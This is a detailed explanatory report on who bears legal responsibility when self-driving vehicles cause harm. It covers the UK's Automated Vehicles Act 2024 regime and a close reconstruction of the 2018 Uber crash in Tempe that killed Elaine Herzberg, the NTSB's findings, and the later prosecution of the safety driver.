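# Who is responsible when a self-driving vehicle kills: UK safety standards, fault and the 2018 Uber crash

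## Who answers for a collision when the car drives itself

A self-driving vehicle, which British statutes call an automated vehicle, can drive itself for at least part of a journey without a human controlling or monitoring it. Companies already carry passengers in such vehicles in several American and Chinese cities, with nobody at the wheel. London could be the first European city to follow, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). When one of these vehicles injures or kills somebody, courts, insurers and ministers will need to know who is responsible.

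Road law in Britain, as elsewhere, developed around human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, only a person who drives can commit the offences of careless and dangerous driving, and courts judge that person against the standard of a competent and careful driver. An injured pedestrian usually sues the same person for negligence, and the driver's compulsory insurance pays. When a car drives itself, there is no driver to prosecute or sue. The owner may not have been watching the road, and the programmers were not in the car. The pedestrian may be able to sue the manufacturer over a defective product, but proving a defect in driving software takes experts, money and years.

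In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. A safety driver sat in the driving seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Much of the argument since has been about how to divide the blame between the driver and Uber.

The UK Parliament decided how to divide responsibility in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, but most of the Act is not yet in force. As of December 2026, a person who sits behind the wheel on a British road, ready to take over from the software, is still legally the driver.

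### Driver assistance and self-driving

Driver assistance features steer or brake while the human must keep watching the road and remains the driver. Tesla's most advanced system is a current example. In Europe, the company has dropped the name FSD, short for Full Self-Driving, and now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving (Salisbury, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*). From 7 January 2027, businesses in the UK may use "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and several similar terms in marketing to the public only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves (Simmons & Simmons, 2026, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*). A narrow description such as "autonomous emergency braking" stays lawful.

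Engineers use a finer scale of six levels, set by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving, at Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the human watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives and watches the road, but a human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car drives without human help inside set limits, such as one city or one type of road. A Level 5 car has no such limits.

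A number on that scale describes what the designers intend the vehicle to do, and does not settle whether a particular person had a duty to watch the road. A prototype robotaxi is Level 4 because its makers intend it to need no human. It stays at Level 4 whether or not a safety driver is on board, although the safety driver's presence matters a great deal in the law of collisions.

Section 1 of the 2024 Act sets a yes-or-no test, called the self-driving test, rather than a scale. A vehicle passes if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally using a given feature. It travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Ministers will apply the test separately to each feature and setting, so the same car might pass on motorways and fail in town centres.

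In *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the barrister Scarlett Milligan reads the Act as rejecting a "halfway house" in which software drives but the human is answerable for scrutinising it. Her reason is that people who are not actively driving lose their awareness of the road and cannot retake control safely at short notice, so they would perform that duty badly. On her reading, if a feature counts as automated, the person in the seat can rely on it.

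Companies still test self-driving cars with a person monitoring them. A car with a safety driver is not travelling autonomously under the statutory definition, because somebody is monitoring it. However good its software, it falls into the same legal category as a family car with lane-keeping. The Tempe vehicle also had a safety driver, as do London's first robotaxis.

### Four kinds of responsibility

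"Who is responsible?" can be a question about criminal guilt, a regulator's penalty, compensation or the cause of the crash, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others. Parliament created three new legal roles that affect all four questions. The authorised self-driving entity is the company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The licensed operator is the company that oversees journeys with nobody on board who can take over. The user-in-charge is the person in the driving seat of an authorised vehicle who is not driving while its self-driving feature is on.

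| Kind of responsibility | Who can bear it in December 2026 | Who can bear it under the full 2024 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | The driver, including a safety driver; a company under general law, such as corporate manslaughter | A human driver, as now; the user-in-charge for matters other than the driving itself; companies and their managers, notably for false or withheld safety information |
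| Regulatory penalty | A private hire operator or driver, who can lose a licence | The authorised self-driving entity (the manufacturer, the developer or another company that takes on the role) and the licensed operator |
| Civil compensation | The driver's insurer, or the vehicle's insurer if the vehicle is on the government's self-driving list | The vehicle's insurer first, then any party at fault from which the insurer recovers the money |
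| Blame-free investigation | Nobody; the inspectors' powers are not in force | Nobody; inspectors look for causes |

Suppose the whole scheme is running, and an authorised car goes through a red light and injures a cyclist while its user-in-charge reads a book. The police would normally prosecute the driver, but under section 47 of the 2024 Act a user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle is driving itself. This immunity does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so it would not protect a drunk user-in-charge. The company could still be guilty of a crime if it had hidden a known fault from the government, and a prosecutor would have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

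Under the regulatory route, the Secretary of State for Transport will be able to act without a trial, ordering the authorised self-driving entity to put the problem right, make amends to road users or pay a penalty once satisfied that the vehicle has committed a "traffic infraction". That means anything that would be an offence, or would attract a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. Because software has no intentions, section 44 assumes that nothing can be proved about this imaginary driver's state of mind. Running a red light still counts as an infraction because it requires no such proof, but an offence that depends on intent does not count. False or withheld safety information can lead to a monetary penalty or a conviction, but a company cannot receive both for the same information.

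Neither route is designed mainly to compensate the cyclist. Compensation comes under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires the insurer of a vehicle that was driving itself to pay the injured person directly. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Its payment does not establish anyone's guilt. Specialists sometimes confuse criminal and civil liability. Milligan cites sections 47 to 49 for the view that the user-in-charge escapes both, but section 47 expressly removes only liability for offences.

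Finally, inspectors would want to know why the car missed the light. Parliament made it their main purpose to understand and reduce the risks of authorised vehicles. Establishing blame is no part of that purpose, following the model of the bodies that investigate air, marine and rail accidents. The usual argument for this is that engineers speak more freely to someone who is not preparing a case against them. An inspector's report may still contain findings from which a reader could infer blame, but it may not offer an opinion on blame. Inspectors will be able to require the police to let them interview a witness first, even one under suspicion. The Act leaves later regulations to decide whether a court may admit the report as evidence.

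### The law from 2018 to the full scheme

After a consultation in 2016, the government announced in January 2017 that it would regulate self-driving vehicles in "waves of reform", as Milligan recounts. The 2018 Act was the first wave, and its insurance provisions came into force on 21 April 2021. The Act did not address when a driver or manufacturer is liable. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official law reform bodies, began reviewing that question in 2018, published three consultation papers and delivered their final report on 26 January 2022. A bill based on their recommendations entered the House of Lords in November 2023 and became the Automated Vehicles Act on 20 May 2024.

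Apart from some general provisions, each part of an Act of this kind takes effect only when ministers make regulations bringing it into force. The then Transport Secretary hoped self-driving vehicles would be on the roads as soon as 2026, but Auto Express reported in *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* that the Department for Transport had moved its target to the second half of 2027. On 10 June 2025 the department confirmed that date for the full scheme and promised small pilots without safety drivers from spring 2026.

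The parts of the 2024 Act now in force have little to do with fault in a collision. Since 1 January 2026 the old offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have extended to software. Most of Part 5 has applied since 15 May 2026, including the automated passenger services permit, which covers taxi-like or bus-like services with or without a safety driver. Ministers grant the permit, but a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which is treated as given if the authority doesn't respond within six weeks. Applications for the pilot scheme opened on 22 May, according to Simmons & Simmons.

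A permit settles licensing, since the vehicle is not legally a taxi, private hire vehicle or bus while the permit applies. It does not make anyone the authorised self-driving entity, because the sections that would create that role are not yet in force. Section 84, which provides civil sanctions against permit holders who break their conditions, is not in force either. If a driverless pilot service began before the rest of the scheme and one of its cars hit a pedestrian, the case would therefore depend largely on the general law of negligence, product liability and corporate crime, and on any conditions in the permit. This gap in the law may be short-lived.

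So far nobody has had to test it. Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but under the older rules. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must stay in the seat, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software drives. At that time, no operator in London had finished the first stage of the new permit process. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee still described driverless passenger services as yet to launch in Europe. On 19 October the transport journalist Christian Wolmar, in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026), counted a couple of dozen vehicles on test in the capital, each with a safety driver in control.

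Everything else is either enacted but not yet in force or only proposed. The rest depends on the statement of safety principles, which sets the standard for judging whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test. The transport minister Simon Lightwood published a draft on 17 June 2026 and promised, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), to put a final version to Parliament in 2027. The draft contains ten principles, according to the law firm CMS in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation closed on 9 September. Under section 2, ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses approve the first statement. Without an authorised vehicle, there can be no user-in-charge, authorised self-driving entity or traffic infraction, whatever else comes into force.

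The detailed regulations are further behind. The UK government's call for evidence, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, covered authorisation, transition demands (the vehicle's requests that the user-in-charge take back control), operator licensing and insurance. It closed on 5 March 2026, and Simmons & Simmons found no government response by late July. Business Car reported a plan to consult again in the second half of 2026 and have regulations in place from the second half of 2027, a date that has already slipped once.

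### Northern Ireland

The scheme covers England, Wales and Scotland. Section 98 of the 2024 Act extends to Northern Ireland only the general provisions and some amendments to statutes that already applied there. Northern Ireland therefore has no authorisation scheme, immunity for the user-in-charge, penalties for companies under the scheme, passenger permits or inspectors, and the draft safety principles do not apply there. A driver who takes an authorised car on the ferry from Cairnryan to Belfast will lose the immunity and be responsible for the car's driving under Northern Ireland's road traffic law, which is a matter for the Assembly at Stormont.

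## What happened in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Most of the public evidence about Elaine Herzberg's death comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its staff examined the car, Uber's software logs, video from inside and outside the vehicle, and the safety driver's phone records. Their findings are in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which the NTSB's board adopted on 19 November 2019.

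Like the inspectors planned for Britain, the NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability. US law also forbids anyone to use its report in a civil claim for damages over the same accident. The board's ranking of causes therefore does not show who should pay damages or be punished. Arizona prosecutors later made their own decision to charge the safety driver.

At 9:58 pm on Sunday 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was heading north on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, just under the 45 mph limit. Uber's self-driving car division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted it with the company's own automated driving system. The system had been in control for about 19 minutes, and the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. A 44-year-old safety driver, whom the NTSB calls the "vehicle operator", sat in the driving seat with nobody beside her.

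Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the central reservation on the car's left. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The nearest pedestrian crossing was 380 feet (116 metres) further north. Signs on the central reservation told pedestrians not to cross, but a decorative brick pattern there looked like a path. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

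### The last six seconds

Investigators built a timeline from a replay of the sensor data that Uber gave them. Radar detected the pedestrian first, and the system's later labels for her came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
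| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, switching several times | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane; plan to steer round to the right |
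| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane; emergency, with braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Safety driver turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, 5.6 seconds before the collision, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead of the car and 10 feet out from the central reservation. The system tracked her from then until the collision but never labelled her a pedestrian.

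The label mattered because the software used it to predict where an object would go. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the technical papers behind the main report, the software gave an object a goal based on its label, such as following its lane. It then calculated likely paths from that goal and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. When the label changed, the software discarded the history. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

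Herzberg was walking steadily across the road from left to right. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of her movement and began tracking her as a new object. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software wrongly assumed that she was travelling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It therefore alternated between treating her as stationary and as moving parallel to the Volvo, and neither prediction put her on a collision course.

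The software's design also "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB. It assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crossing. Elsewhere it could predict a crossing path from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. Discarding the position history was probably the worse fault, because a series of positions running from left to right would have pointed towards the Volvo's lane even under a wrong label, whereas a jaywalking model would not have helped with somebody labelled as a bicycle.

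At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as an unknown, stationary object partly in the Volvo's lane and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three-tenths of a second later she was fully in the car's path, so the plan was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency for the first time. The Volvo was already slowing a little, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. It hit her at 39 mph. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

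The NTSB's preliminary figures, which Fortune (2018) reported two months after the crash, still circulate. In those findings, the car's system detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact and, at 1.3 seconds, determined that emergency braking was needed. The final report revised these figures to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.

### The braking rule

Uber had limited how hard its software could brake. The system could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity, and could increase that deceleration no faster than 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classed the situation as an emergency and started what Uber called action suppression. It held back its braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, unless the safety driver took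 over sooner. The system gave the safety driver no audible alert when this second began.

When the one-second pause ended, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. Uber told the investigators it feared that the car would brake violently for something that was not there. The NTSB accepted that a short pause could be reasonable in a system still in development, but it concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

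The logged speeds allow an estimate of how these rules affected the crash. The estimate is not the NTSB's, and it ignores the time brakes take to build up force. The Volvo covered about 22 metres between the start of the emergency and the impact: 18.7 metres during the suppressed second and 3.6 metres in the remaining fifth of a second. A car that starts at speed *u* and brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d* ends at speed *v*, where *v*² = *u*² − 2*ad*. The Volvo's starting speed was 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on that road.

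| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (both Uber limits) | 30 to 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 18 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | The car stops about 1.5 metres short |

The car needed to decelerate at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. That was slightly less than it could manage but more than Uber allowed, so the software treated the collision as unavoidable, even though the brakes could in principle have prevented it. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 14 mph, though this calculation leaves out the extra time she would have had to walk clear as the car slowed.

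Under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², longer than the car had left. Even if Uber had let the software brake immediately to soften the crash, that limit would have kept the impact speed above 30 mph. The lower figure in the table includes the gentle slowing already under way. Full braking at 0.92 g, starting at the end of the suppressed second, would have cut the speed only to about 36 mph.

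### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

The XC90 came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car and switched off when Uber's system took over. In 2018 Fortune reported Uber's explanation that switching them off would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Uber and Volvo later told the NTSB that the systems were switched off because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between commands from two systems. Federal rules did not require automatic emergency braking, so switching it off broke no vehicle standard.

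Volvo simulated what its equipment would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. If the driver did not react, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

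These results probably overstate how well the system would have performed. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. According to the NTSB, the pedestrian function operated at speeds up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by at most 28 mph. The Volvo was travelling at nearly 44 mph when the simulated brakes came on, so even the maximum reduction would have left it at about 16 mph. However, independent testing suggests that the system could have helped. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a standard 2017 XC90 towards a moving dummy with a bicycle at the speed of the crash, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that the factory system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

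It found more firmly that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its functions. In some respects, Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced. That left the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency.

### What the safety driver was doing

An inward-facing camera recorded the safety driver's eyes. For 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the previous lap. In the nearly three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The last one began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it. The second in which the system suppressed braking therefore began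 while she was looking down, and the alarm sounded when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

The safety driver told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet, on which safety drivers noted unusual events. But the tablet's records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from the streaming provider show that her account was playing a television programme continuously from 9:16 pm to 9:59 pm. Her phone was out of the camera's view. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue. Nobody tested her for drugs or alcohol, but a police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no grounds for a test.

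The NTSB warned against relying on video from the car's forward-facing cameras, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, seemingly too late for anyone to react. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. Four nights after the crash, Tempe police placed an officer of similar height, in similar dark clothing and holding a bicycle, along Herzberg's likely route. A second officer drove the Volvo towards her and could see her from 637 feet (194 metres). The second officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but is weak evidence of when an ordinary driver would have noticed her. A separate analysis found that nothing blocked the safety driver's view during the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

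The NTSB took into account that the car was coming out of a gentle bend when its radar first detected Herzberg, and that drivers in a bend rarely look beyond their lane. The Volvo reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet (74 metres) away and Herzberg had just stepped into the lane to its left. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond, and could have stopped by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight.

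The NTSB seems to have set that deadline by counting back 2.1 seconds from the impact, the time the car needed to stop. But a car braking to a halt covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at a steady speed. Two seconds before the impact, the Volvo was almost 40 metres away and could have stopped in a little over 21. The safety driver therefore probably had longer to react than the NTSB estimated, which strengthens its finding that an attentive person could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

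### Automation complacency

The board described the safety driver's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The research it cited found that people are poor at noticing rare failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. The driver had completed this loop 73 times in self-driving mode. In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, asked why anyone would look at a phone in that position, and pointed to those uneventful trips.

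Streaming a television programme is a choice, unlike letting one's mind wander, and the NTSB called the 26.5-second look "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". But its understanding of complacency covers both. In its advice on driver assistance, the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* includes "unintentional mindwandering or intentional misuse" among the ways complacent drivers disengage. Complacency in this sense helps a company predict what the people in its cars will do, but it does not excuse the operator, who may still have known that she was breaking a rule.

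The safety driver had reason to know that Uber banned hand-held phones. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that trainers went over the ban in her first weeks and that posters beside the drivers' lounge repeated it. She had signed an agreement to follow the company's driving rules, but had not separately signed the phone policy. Uber also required its safety drivers to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake.

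### How Uber supervised its safety drivers

When she joined in June 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat in the driving seat and watched the road, while the other sat beside them and recorded anything unusual the software did on a laptop. Uber removed the second person in autumn 2017, saying that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB observed that a single safety driver had more to do and had to look away from the road to use the tablet. There was also no longer a second person who might spot a hazard or remind the driver to watch for one.

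The cameras could have provided a partial substitute. Uber recorded every safety driver on video, but its managers told investigators that they checked the footage infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible breach. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber's written policy was to dismiss drivers for this, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The Tempe centre employed 254 safety drivers at the time of the crash. Since managers checked so little footage, 18 is probably an undercount, and Uber could have seen from those cases alone that its rule was not working. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the safety driver in the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

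Uber's self-driving division had a technical team working on system safety, but no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, did that job as an extra duty. The division's drug-testing policy called for tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but the safety driver never took one.

### How the board ranked the causes

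The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her phone had distracted her visually throughout the trip. It then listed three contributing failures by Uber's self-driving division:

1. inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
2. ineffective oversight of its safety drivers
3. a lack of adequate ways of dealing with their automation complacency

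The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It then listed two "further factors": Herzberg crossed the road away from a crossing while impaired, and the Arizona Department of Transportation did too little to oversee testing.

IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, opened the board's meeting by describing the actions of both the software and the safety driver as "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's safety culture. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

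The same evidence supports both his remarks and the ranking that puts the safety driver first, though the two are hard to reconcile. If she had been watching, she could probably have stopped the car. If Uber had kept a second person on board, checked its video or left Volvo's automatic braking switched on, Herzberg might well have lived even though the driver was distracted. The board's ranking starts with the failure closest in time to the impact. Someone asking which failure would have been easiest to predict and correct could reasonably have started with Uber, which had months to act.

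Herzberg's contribution to the crash is less certain than her place in the list suggests. Arizona law required her to give way to traffic when crossing where she did, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians. A blood test found methamphetamine at a level that, in the NTSB's view, strongly indicated impairment. The NTSB did not establish whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would slow down for her, and it concluded only that her behaviour was "possibly due" to the drug. The video shows her looking over her right shoulder towards the Volvo about a second before it hit her. Uber's training had prepared safety drivers for people crossing in the wrong place, so Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians to cross as she did.

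Arizona placed few requirements on Uber's testing. The governor's 2015 executive order allowed testing as long as a licensed person could direct the vehicle if necessary. A second order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, required companies testing with nobody in the car to submit a written safety statement. Uber always had someone on board, so it submitted nothing. The first order also created an oversight committee. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the committee met only twice, and a representative told investigators that many other states' laws "stifled innovation". Neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any safety information from the companies.

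Other states were stricter. California already required a permit, specialised training for safety drivers and prior testing in controlled conditions. Pennsylvania issued guidance four months after the crash that called for a second person in any test car going above 25 mph, or enhanced training for a single safety driver. Officials there told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance.

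### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later. The company resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 mph. It had changed most of the things that the investigators criticised:

- Each car again carried two people, and a new camera sounded a chime when the person in the driving seat looked away for several seconds. It also sent a report to a supervisor.
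- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on during self-driving. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should take priority.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for people crossing anywhere.
- Uber abolished the one-second suppression, let the software brake to soften a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.
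- A separate safety department, under an experienced manager, took over training and operational safety from the operations department.

Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking in time to prevent the collision. The company ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied closely, which weakens the evidence. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but its cars were by then travelling at 25 mph or less, where there is more time to check a hazard before braking. The test did not show whether the same settings would work at 45 mph. Still, Uber removed the technical obstacle to using Volvo's brakes within nine months of the crash, which suggests that it could have done so beforehand.

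The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system, which the company expected to take four to five years. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive safety drivers, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, to urge other states to do the same. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to make companies' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to judge whether each plan had adequate safeguards. Only 16 developers had submitted a self-assessment by then, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. In written testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB (2019) said that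 it remained concerned about safety culture at other developers.

In its reply of March 2020, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory. It argued that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information, and that a voluntary approach was the quickest route to openness and safety. Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that Uber promised that August to publish more about its safety practices. The NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber in April 2024, but another developer had by then acquired the self-driving division, so the closure does not prove that Uber completed the work. The NTSB lists no closing date for either recommendation to NHTSA. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* notes that there are still no federal requirements for managing safety risks when companies test self-driving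 vehicles on public roads.

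## Who was held responsible for the Tempe death and later fatal crashes

Uber paid Elaine Herzberg's family and never faced a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser offence than the original charge.

### The settlements

Vanian's *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (2018) reports that on 29 March 2018, eleven days after the crash, a lawyer for the family told Reuters that "the matter has been resolved", without revealing the terms. The settlement money went to Herzberg's husband and her daughter, Christine Wood, who later put the sum in the low millions of dollars. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's parents and son some months later.

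Because Uber settled, no court decided whether it had been negligent, or how fault should be divided between the company, its employee and a pedestrian who had crossed in the wrong place. The payments are weak evidence of negligence, since companies also settle to avoid cost and publicity.

Wood separately sued the state of Arizona for negligence. The state's lawyers replied that Uber was "vicariously liable" for Vasquez, meaning that an employer must pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work. The case was dismissed, but the doctrine helps explain why the money came from Uber. In a civil court, proof that Vasquez had been careless would have helped the family make Uber pay, whereas a conviction of Vasquez alone would not require Uber to pay anything.

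### The decision not to charge Uber

Within days of the crash, Sylvia Moir, then Tempe's police chief, told a newspaper that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and left open the possibility of charges against Vasquez, the safety driver. Three days after the crash, Uber representatives presented their early findings to the police and federal investigators. According to a police record that Wired describes, they said that the software had detected Herzberg and done nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her was Vasquez's job.

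The county attorney for Maricopa, the county that includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest from earlier work with Uber, so the file went to Sheila Polk, the county attorney for Yavapai. She returned it on 4 March 2019 with a letter saying there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation (Polk, 2019), but she gave no reasons. She may have thought that the evidence was too weak, or that Arizona law could not treat bad management as a crime in these circumstances. Only the first reason would leave room to prosecute another company in a similar case if the evidence were stronger.

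Polk made no decision about Vasquez. Her conclusion on Uber removed the conflict of interest, so she sent the rest of the case back to Maricopa. She advised the police to have an expert work out what the person in the driving seat would or should have seen, because she thought the video probably gave a false impression of the night.

She wrote eight months before the NTSB criticised Uber's safety culture, but some people inside the company had already given warnings. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers. He complained that some of the car division's safety drivers seemed poorly trained and had damaged cars nearly every other day in February. He asked the company to put a second person back in each car and shrink the fleet. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the safety drivers,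 told Wired that his colleagues had been "very uneasy" about the move to one person, an arrangement companies normally reserve for more mature software. Uber says cost played no part in the decision.

A technical programme manager later phoned the detective leading the investigation. In the recorded 48-minute call, he said that Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to get cars on the road, and that he feared Vasquez would take too much of the blame. The call seems to have had little effect. None of this proves a crime, but it would have given a prosecutor a starting point for showing that managers had disregarded a known danger.

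### The case against Vasquez

A Maricopa County grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty the next month, the Canadian radio station CKOM reported. She faced four to eight years in prison. Allister Adel, then the county attorney, spoke of the case as ordinary distracted driving. In a statement quoted by Voice Media Group, she said that people who get behind the wheel "have a responsibility to control and operate that vehicle". Adel made no allowance for the software doing the driving or for Uber paying Vasquez to test it.

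Prosecutors argued that Vasquez had been watching the talent show *The Voice* on a phone near her right knee. The streaming service Hulu had confirmed that her personal phone was playing the programme. A detective who had watched the video from inside the car told the grand jury that she looked towards her knee at least 166 times, sometimes smiling or laughing, and could easily have avoided the collision if she had not been watching television. Tempe police had calculated that a driver watching the road could have stopped more than 42 feet (13 metres) short of Herzberg. Arizona law forbids drivers from watching television broadcasts.

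In June 2022 Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, told the county attorney in *Demand For Dismissal* (2022) that the police had confused her two phones. They said her personal phone, in a bright gold case, had the Hulu app and was on the passenger seat, playing the programme's sound through the car's speakers. The phone by her knee, in a black case, was her work phone, which they said Uber required her to keep watching for messages from headquarters on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They also said Uber allowed and even encouraged its safety drivers to listen to shows to stay alert during quiet hours.

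The lawyers accused the prosecutors of misleading the grand jury, whose questions fill half of the 50-page transcript. The prosecutors had already said, in response to an earlier motion, that Vasquez was free to present her "alternative account of the events" at trial, and that they had no duty to put every possible defence to a grand jury. They described the procedure fairly, but did not answer the question of the phones.

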